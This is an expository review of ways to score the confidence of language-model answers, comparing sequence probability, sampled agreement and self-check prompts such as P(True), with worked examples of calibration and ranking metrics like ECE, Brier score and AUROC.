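# Self-check prompts versus sequence probability as confidence scores in small and large instruction-tuned language models

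## Confidence scores and what it means for them to be calibrated

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". One way to get a confidence score for that answer is to read the probability that the model gave to "Canberra" when it wrote the answer. The other is to ask the model, for instance by showing it the answer and asking whether the answer is correct.

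Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for short factual answers, asking a model for its confidence usually gave better scores than the answer's probability, which they estimated by repeated sampling. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, found that token probability gave much better scores than asking with a small model and about equally good scores with a large one. However, they used different models, and their answers were database queries, which are much longer.

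Before anyone can say which study to follow, "better" needs a meaning, and it turns out to have two.

### Tokens and training

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. "Canberra" may be a single token or several. If there are several, multiplying their probabilities gives the sequence probability of the answer:

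p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer has a sequence probability whether or not anyone wants a confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call it the only confidence signal that exists by construction, since a model has to be prompted to state its confidence.

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, typically on examples of requests with good replies. Many models also undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparison without reinforcement learning.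 The training that follows pretraining is commonly called post-training.

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. According to Tian and colleagues, RLHF instead encourages the model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, regardless of the relative frequency of the alternatives.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) gives the usual example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a score over a set of answers, so a single answer can't be well or badly calibrated. If a model gives the answer "Canberra" a confidence of 0.8 and the answer is right, we still can't tell whether 0.8 was a good number.

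The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, take the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and note the gap between them. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

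An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration, but papers calculate ECE differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also uses ten, but puts the same number of predictions in each. Tian and colleagues square the gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so a gap of 0.3 counts as 0.09. ECE figures from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparison, even when the models and questions match.

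The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is again better. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that one can push ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy.

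### Ranking: AUROC and the selective curves

A confidence score can also be judged by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half a win. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size.

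Selective prediction, where a system gives some answers and withholds others, has its own measures. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) set out the main one, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. To calculate the AURC, one adds answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and averages the error rates after each addition. A lower AURC is better. In their example, an image classifier was wrong on about 29% of all images, but on only about 6% of those it accepted after rejecting the less confident half.

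Plotting accuracy instead of error flips the same curve vertically. The area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage is 1 minus the AURC, so higher is better. Tian and colleagues report this area as "AUC". Ramachandran and Sarawagi also have a column headed "AUC", but theirs is the area under the ROC curve, so the two columns cannot be compared directly.

The difference matters because the selective areas also depend on how often the model is right. If confidence scores are uninformative, AURC equals the overall error rate, so a more accurate model gets a better AURC, while AUROC is 0.5 regardless of accuracy. Geifman and colleagues address this by subtracting the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would get. When two models are equally accurate, AURC and AUROC mostly agree. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case,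 one model's ROC curve dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC fails basic requirements for a summary measure and proposes a modified area instead.

### Ten answers, two scores

Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. Score A is 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one. Score B is 0.6 for all ten.

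There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Score A is higher for the right answer in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. Score B is the same for both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

With ten equal bins, all of A's scores fall in the top bin. Their mean is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6, so A's ECE is the difference, 0.374. B's scores also fall in one bin, but their mean and the accuracy are both 0.6, so B's ECE is 0. A's Brier score is (6 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.95²) / 10, or 0.361, and B's is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10, or 0.24.

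| Measure | Score A | Score B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.4 | A |
| Area under selective accuracy and coverage (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.6 | A |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.374 | 0 | B |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.24 | B |

"Better confidence" can mean better ranking or better calibration, and in this example the two criteria favor different scores. Score A identifies every mistake but is extremely overconfident, while Score B, a constant 0.6, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, its term for ranking.

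It may seem odd that the Brier score, which is supposed to reward informative forecasts, prefers B. The reason shows up when one splits it into parts, a step known as the Murphy decomposition:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with the same score. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of those groups departs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both scores. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.361 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.361 for A and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for B. Score A has the highest possible resolution, but its total is worse than B's because its calibration error is even larger.

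*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for a score based on consensus in the model's behaviour, a difference well within the noise. Yet the consensus score had more than double the resolution. The two signals covered different sets of questions, so the factor of two is rough, but ECE alone would not have shown the difference in resolution.

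### Rescaling

A score like A is easy to recalibrate by using a small set of answers marked right or wrong to fit a function that turns raw scores into better calibrated ones. Three methods are common.

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities, by a constant called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Fitting means choosing the temperature that makes the marked answers most likely. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective. It cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

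Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a slope, adds a constant, and converts the result back into a probability. The constant can shift all the scores up or down. Temperature scaling has no constant, so it can only move scores towards or away from 0.5.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error on the marked answers. Because it assumes no particular formula, it is more flexible but also more prone to overfitting when there are few marked answers.

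A strictly increasing rescaling cannot change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the scores order the answers. Temperature scaling of a single confidence score and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both strictly increasing. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but its flat steps can turn different scores into ties, which can change AUROC. Temperature scaling across the options of a multiple-choice question can also change AUROC. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, stress that a temperature never changes the order of the options within a question, but it can change which of two questions has the more confident top answer.

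In the ten-answer example, isotonic regression would map 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0, reducing A's ECE and Brier score to zero. Temperature scaling could not do this, because 0.95 would stay above 0.5 at any temperature. No recalibration method would improve B's scores, because any function must map every 0.6 to the same number, and 0.6 is already the best one.

Ten answers are far too few for a fit that is reliable on new questions. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the marked set contains no errors, the fitted temperature goes to zero and the model becomes completely certain of every answer. Still, a bad scale is easier to fix than a bad ranking, because it takes only a few hundred labels, while a bad ranking requires a different score.

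### Who needs ranking and who needs calibration

A system that abstains (declines to answer when unsure) or routes doubtful answers to a stronger model or a person needs a score that ranks answers well, because it has to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Score A would do this perfectly with any cut-off between 0.95 and 0.99. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for a related reason, which is that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but can still rank answers correctly.

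Yona and colleagues show that when confidence scores rank answers poorly, a model must discard many correct answers to avoid errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They found that most published AUROCs for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

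The cut-off does depend on scale. Someone has to choose it using marked answers, and it stops working if the scores later shift. Kim and Kang therefore advise setting it in the context where the system will use the score.

A probability shown to users needs to be calibrated because they will take it at face value. Someone who sees "95%" beside each of A's four wrong answers can't tell that A gives this score to wrong answers. But even a calibrated score may not be useful. If every answer is marked 60%, the user learns how often the model is right but can't tell which answers to check.

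Even average calibration holds only for the mix of questions on which it was measured. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, warn that a score can be well calibrated on a benchmark and badly miscalibrated on any part of it. If B's six right answers were all about geography and its four wrong ones all about chemistry, then 0.6 would be too low for every geography question and much too high for every chemistry question, even though the ECE would be zero.

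## Reading confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens

An answer of n tokens has token probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability, which is only one way to combine them into a single confidence score.

Software usually reports token probabilities as their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, a token at 0.99 has about −0.01, and a token at 0.4 has about −0.92. Adding logprobs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and it avoids products too small for a computer to store.

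The calculation should include the special token that marks the end of the answer. Without it, the score for "Washington" is the probability that the answer begins with that word, which also covers "Washington, D.C."

### Four ways to combine the probabilities

Ramachandran and Sarawagi compare four rules:

Product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Minimum = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

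Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The product of the token probabilities is the sequence probability, which is the chance that the model would write exactly this answer if it picked each token at random according to its own probabilities. Their geometric mean is the length-normalised likelihood, which equals the exponential of the average logprob. Some papers flip the sign of the average logprob and call it "loss", and others report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean. Both rank answers as the geometric mean does, except that lower values mean higher confidence.

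Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The product is 0.67 and the other three scores are 0.99. The table compares this answer with three less certain ones of the same length.

| 40-token answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token at 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One token at 0.4, the rest at 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.968 | 0.4 | 0.975 |
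| Two tokens at 0.4, the rest at 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.946 | 0.4 | 0.961 |
| Every token at 0.968 | 0.27 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 |

A single token at 0.4 cuts the product from 0.67 to 0.27, wherever it appears in the answer. The answer in the last row has the same product, although none of its tokens is very doubtful. The product measures the total doubt, not whether it is concentrated in one token or spread across the answer.

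The geometric mean can't separate those two answers either. It ranks answers of equal length in the same order as the product, because it is the product raised to a fixed power. But its scale is different, so one doubtful token in 40 lowers the geometric mean only from 0.99 to 0.968, which still looks like near certainty.

The minimum token probability does separate them, at 0.4 against 0.968. However, it is the same whether an answer has one doubtful token, two or ten.

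A single low-probability token affects the arithmetic mean least, lowering it by at most 1/40 in an answer of this length. If the doubtful token had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.4, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.965, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.787 and the product to 0.00007.

For any answer, the product of the token probabilities is at most their minimum, which is at most their geometric mean, which is at most their arithmetic mean. So two papers can report very different confidence for the same model and answer because they combine the token probabilities differently.

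### The length objection

The product of the token probabilities falls as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is right. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.96 for 4 tokens, 0.67 for 40 and 0.018 for 400. A 4-token answer with every token at 0.9 has a product of 0.66, about the same as the 40-token answer, although the model's confidence in each token was much lower.

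In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied how to tell the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, using base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For each question, they let the model write its most likely answer, token by token, and averaged the loss over the tokens. They considered summing the loss, which is equivalent to multiplying the token probabilities, but this would have made length a confounding variable. For example, harder problems naturally need longer answers on HumanEval, a benchmark where models write Python functions that have to pass tests.

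The averaged loss helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it was low more often for right answers than for wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, the 52-billion-parameter model did poorly on all the problems where its loss was high.

The HumanEval argument can also support the product. If harder problems need longer answers, and models fail more often on harder problems, then a score that penalises length will push many wrong answers down the ranking. Length is a crude signal, and the penalty also pushes down right answers to hard problems, but the net effect on AUROC could well be positive. Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the product was the best of the four rules on database queries.

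Averaging also has a length problem, because one low-probability token lowers the score less in a longer answer. If one token has a probability of 0.4 and the rest have 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.79 for a 4-token answer, 0.968 for 40 tokens and 0.988 for 400. The low-probability token might be the only one that matters, such as the year in a long sentence about a battle.

The way a model divides words into tokens can also affect the confidence score. Suppose a model gives the first piece of "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and every later piece a probability of 1, because nothing else could follow. The product is 0.6 however many pieces there are. The geometric mean is 0.6 if the word is one token, 0.77 if it is two and 0.84 if it is three, though the model gives the city the same probability in all three cases. The product therefore seems safer for short answers, where its length penalty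 is small anyway.

### Paraphrases and repeated sampling

The second objection is that a sequence probability measures only one exact wording, while a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "The capital is Canberra", 0.15 to "It's Canberra" and 0.05 to other cities. The model assigns a total probability of 0.95 to the right city, but if it answers "Canberra", the sequence probability is only 0.5.

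None of the four rules fixes this. A token may have a probability of 0.4 because the model split probability between two cities or between "the" and "a", and the probability alone doesn't show which.

Neither objection applies to multiple-choice questions if the model answers with a letter, since each option is then a single token with a fixed wording. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated in this format, but less so when they had to write out the chosen option in full.

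For open questions, the usual reply is to sample. One asks the same question many times, letting the model pick tokens at random according to its probabilities, and then groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of samples in a group is the sampled label probability of that answer:

Sampled label probability = samples that give this answer / all samples

If ten sampled answers are "Canberra" four times, "The capital is Canberra" three times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once, then Canberra gets a confidence of 0.7. This method counts whole answers, so it has no built-in length penalty. It also doesn't need token probabilities, so it can replace sequence probability when a provider hides them.

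A related method computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

Entropy = −Σ over groups of (share of group) × log(share of group)

The entropy is 0 if all samples agree and about 0.80 in the Canberra example. Ramachandran and Sarawagi describe a version by Kuhn and colleagues that adds up the confidence scores of the answers in each group, instead of counting samples, before taking the entropy. Entropy applies to the question, not to a particular answer, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would get the same value. It can flag a question as doubtful but can't be used to choose between answers.

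Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and the resulting score is still rough. It moves in steps of 0.1, and if the true probability is 0.7, its standard error is about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 takes around a hundred samples. The method also needs a way to judge which answers mean the same thing, which is easy for capital cities but hard for paragraphs. If no two samples match, every answer gets the lowest possible score. A wrong answer can also get a score of 1 if the model repeats it in every sample, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

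The benefit of the extra computation is less clear than one might expect. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared perplexity with semantic uncertainty, a score based on how far repeated answers agree in meaning. They tested both on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), using three sets of short factual questions.

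| Question set | ECE, perplexity | ECE, semantic uncertainty | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, semantic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| NQ-Open | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PopQA | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Sampling gave better calibration than perplexity on all three sets but better ranking on only one. Since a few hundred marked answers can correct bad calibration, someone who has both token probabilities and marked answers may gain little from sampling. However, these results come from only one model, and perplexity isn't the strongest baseline because it ignores paraphrases and averages uncertainty about a few tokens over the whole answer. On the same questions, asking the model whether its answer was true gave AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.56.

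### Why entropy got worse on code

An early attempt to use entropy shows what can go wrong without grouping. Kadavath and colleagues started from the hypothesis that made-up answers are diverse. If a model knows the answer, its samples should agree, and if it is guessing they should scatter. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy of the answers as

H(A | Q) = average over sampled answers of −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

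On TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average for questions the 52-billion-parameter model got right. On HumanEval, entropy also gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, but its AUROC fell as the models grew. Kadavath and colleagues attribute this decline to larger models solving harder problems and often writing many different correct programs. High entropy could therefore mean that the model was able to produce several correct solutions. They concluded that entropy is not a robust sign of knowledge, especially in larger models.

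Both standard objections apply to this formula. It treats two programs that do the same thing as different answers, and its value rises with program length because it sums over tokens. Grouping programs by their outputs on the same inputs would address the first problem.

The rule for marking problems as known may also have contributed. A HumanEval problem counted as known if ten attempts had a better than even chance of including a correct one. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts meets that standard, so nearly all the samples for a "known" problem could be wrong, in many different ways.

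Kadavath and colleagues also tried combining 30 sampled answers into a single text and computing its average loss, reasoning that repetitive answers are easier to predict. This signal also got worse on HumanEval as models grew, and they suspected the same cause.

### Sequence probability in 41 open-weight models

The objections matter least when answers are short and their wording is fixed. In intent classification, for example, a voice assistant has to match a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to a label from a list. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open-weight models with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters on this task. They measured calibration on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 labels, mostly of one or two words. They left out their other datasets, where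 labels were longer and models more often wrote something that wasn't a label. They calculated confidence as the product of the token probabilities, with no rescaling.

For eight models, they tested both the base version and the instruction-tuned one.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier, base | Brier, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 | 0.189 | 0.259 |
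| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 | 0.228 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.380 | 0.448 | 0.324 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.188 | 0.251 |

Instruction tuning raised ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three. It cut ECE by more than half in two of those three, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that tuning has no consistent effect on calibration. With 500 requests, the smallest change, in Llama-3.2-1B, could easily be noise.

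The Brier scores are less favorable to tuning, which made them worse in six of the eight pairs. Qwen2.5-7B is unusual because its ECE fell sharply while its Brier score rose slightly. Its accuracy had dropped from 69% to 62%, which counts against the Brier score but not the ECE.

SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct had the highest ECE, 0.768. It was right on only 6.4% of requests, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.83. This isn't evidence about instruction tuning, because the study had no base version of the model for comparison. The model may have been writing fluent text in the wrong format instead of choosing labels. Its accuracy averaged just 0.8% on three other standard datasets, but reached 55% on a set of airline requests where the prompt included five worked examples. Ganesh and colleagues scored any invalid output as wrong and did not analyse such outputs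 separately. A sequence probability measures how likely the text is, so it can be high even when the text doesn't answer the question.

Pythia-1.4B, an older base model that was right 3% of the time and rarely confident, had the lowest ECE. Ganesh and colleagues warn that the best-calibrated model is not necessarily the best model. They also note that the product of token probabilities remains sensitive to label length, even on this dataset.

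### Which services return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities, but users of a commercial service see only what the provider returns, and the leading providers now return little.

OpenAI still lists logprobs, the log probabilities of tokens, among the data its API can return, but not for every model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove the logprobs setting from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so sequence probability is unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return token probabilities, but only when they answer without reasoning.

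Anthropic's compatibility layer lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that part of the reply empty. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own interface for several other missing features, but mentions no alternative for logprobs. The layer also returns only one answer per request, so computing a sampled label probability from a hundred samples takes a hundred requests.

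Google used to offer token probabilities (logprobs) for its Gemini models but has withdrawn them from the newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, in July 2025. Later a developer asked on Google's forum, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, why requests that had worked until that day now produced an error. Another developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that logprobs still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply to that post confirmed that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and described this as intended. An older version of Google Cloud's documentation page *Content generation parameters* explains how to request logprobs, but the newer Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, doesn't list the setting.

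Token probabilities are hidden for many of these models, so nobody outside the company can compute a sequence probability. Outsiders also can't run the kind of self-check that scores an answer by the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Tao and colleagues could use that check and the perplexity score only on open models. For closed models, they used repeated sampling and the confidence the model expressed in its reply, either as a number or in words such as "probably".

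## Asking the model to check its own answer

A self-check puts an existing answer into a new prompt and asks the model whether that answer is correct. In a Boolean self-check, the model chooses between "true" and "false", and the score comes from the probabilities of those two replies. In a probability self-check, the model writes the probability as a number.

### The Boolean self-check

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the prompt that most later work copies. It repeats the question, gives the model's answer as the "Proposed Answer", and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The prompt stops just before the letter, so the next token should be A or B. The score compares their probabilities:

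P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose a model is checking "Canberra" and gives a probability of 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.2 to all other tokens combined. The score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Ramachandran and Sarawagi used the same formula for database queries, with one option for a correct query and one for an incorrect query.

Since the score depends on a single token, it has no built-in length penalty. It should also be the same for "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", but Matta and colleagues found that self-checks could give very different scores to answers with the same meaning.

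Kadavath and colleagues ran the check on base models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking.

### Spelling variants and unexpected replies

If the prompt asks for "True" or "False" instead of a letter, several tokens may count as the same reply, including "True", "true" and versions with a space in front. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds the probabilities of all the variants of each reply. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most likely variant of each.

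Adding the probabilities of spelling variants can give a different confidence score from taking their maximum. If a model gives 0.30 to "True", 0.25 to "true" and 0.40 to "False", adding the variants gives a score of 0.55 / 0.95, or 0.58. Taking the maximum gives 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Adding seems easier to justify, because both spellings mean the same thing.

Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split the answer word into several tokens. Yeom and colleagues found that "True" and "False" were single tokens in all ten models they tested. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one word of the translated pair took several tokens in at least eight of the ten tokenizers. With nine of them, the French score would have been based on a single letter. Yeom and colleagues therefore kept the English labels even when the rest of the prompt was in another language.

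The formula also ignores all probability outside the two options. If p(A) is 0.003 and p(B) is 0.001, the score is still 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have written something else, such as the start of an explanation. Checking that p(A) + p(B) is close to 1 before trusting the score would catch such cases.

One remedy is to let the model write its reply and then look for the verdict in it. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested this on models that take both images and text. One version searches the reply for a "True" or "False" token and uses that token's probability. They found that models that reason before answering were a particular challenge for P(True).

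Yeom and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason first. They read the first-token score for the same answers in both modes, without letting the model write any reasoning. Switching to the reasoning mode lowered the median score from 1.000 to 0.516 and AUROC from 0.862 to 0.572. Presumably the likely next token at that point was the start of the model's reasoning, so the probabilities of "True" and "False" meant little. ECE improved from 0.236 to 0.143, but only because about half the answers were right and the scores had moved towards 0.5.

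Another problem is that commercial services can return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so an answer letter may be missing. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, could see only the top five tokens for GPT-3, and these were often variants of the same letter. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, give a missing letter a low default value based on the least likely token returned. If a service returns no probabilities, one can repeat the check and count how often the model replies "true", as Tian and colleagues did.

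### Asking for a number

In a probability self-check, which doesn't require token probabilities, the model first answers the question and then responds to a second prompt with the probability that its answer is correct, usually between 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues call this two-stage confidence. In their one-stage version, the model gives both the answer and the probability in response to a single prompt.

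The one-stage prompt takes less compute, but asking for a confidence score may change the answer. A two-stage prompt does not affect the answer, so one can compare its score with the sequence probability of the same text. One can also use it to check an answer from another model or a person.

Either version can ask for several guesses. Tian and colleagues asked for two or four, each with its own probability, and kept the guess with the highest probability. They took the idea from psychologists, who had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

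Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared one-stage and two-stage confidence on 99 trivia questions.

| Model and method | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, one-stage | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash, two-stage | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one-stage | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
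| Claude Sonnet 5, two-stage | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |

One-stage confidence was better calibrated for both models. The second prompt made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.776 when 91% of its answers were right. The ranking results are less clear because the models made only nine and eight errors, so the AUROC differences could easily be noise.

Confidence scores that a model writes as numbers are coarse, since one decimal place allows only eleven values from 0 to 1, and a model may use just a few of them. If it writes 0.9 for fifty answers, no cut-off can separate them. A Boolean self-check might give two of those answers 0.97 and 0.91, because it uses a token probability, which can take practically any value in that range.

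Having the model write its confidence as a number also discards information. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of writing "0.9" and a 0.4 probability of writing "0.7". The probability-weighted average is 0.82, but if the model writes its most likely reply, the user sees only 0.9.

A continuous score can still bunch up, however. Matta and colleagues found that both written probabilities and Boolean scores were concentrated near certainty.

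### Showing the model alternatives

A model shown only one proposed answer may not account for better ones. To give the model alternatives, Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, listed them all in the prompt and asked whether a particular one was true. This improved the self-check on all their short-answer tasks, but helped less on programs and written solutions to maths problems. The list may help partly because it shows how often the model gave each answer, which a sampled label probability also uses.

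Ren and colleagues built three methods on this idea. Each begins by sampling four answers and removing duplicates.

Sample-and-select labels the answers A to D and prompts the model to pick the correct one. It chooses the answer whose letter has the highest probability, and uses the logarithm of that probability as its confidence. One weakness is that right answers split the probability between them. If "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are both on the list, each might get 0.48, and the model would seem unsure. Another weakness is that the model has to pick an answer even when all four are wrong.

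Sample-and-evaluate applies a Boolean self-check to each answer separately, with the options "Yes" and "No", and chooses the answer with the highest probability of "Yes". An answer's score doesn't depend on the other answers unless the prompt also lists them, as it does in one version.

The hybrid method uses sample-and-select to choose an answer, then discards that score and runs a separate Boolean self-check on the chosen answer.

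Ren and colleagues also tested a "none of the above" option. Their methods never choose it, but treat its probability as a sign of doubt:

Sample-and-select score = −p(none of the above)

Hybrid score = p(Yes) − p(none of the above)

The hybrid score can be negative, so it can rank answers but isn't a probability.

Kadavath and colleagues had found that replacing one of the options in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. Even their largest model chose it too rarely. The two results are compatible. A model that always gives the option too little probability will rarely choose it, but the probability may still rise when the listed answers are bad, and that is enough for ranking.

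### Self-evaluation against likelihood in 2023

Ren and colleagues compared these methods with sequence probability and length-normalised likelihood, using GPT-3 and PaLM-2 Large, then a leading Google model. The two tests were 1,000 summaries of Reddit posts and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One question asks what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The researchers used other models, trained on human ratings, to classify whether the outputs were good. The table gives AUROC.

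| Score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Sample-and-select | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sample-and-select, "none of the above" | 0.73 | not available | 0.50 |
| Sample-and-evaluate | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sample-and-evaluate, other answers shown | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
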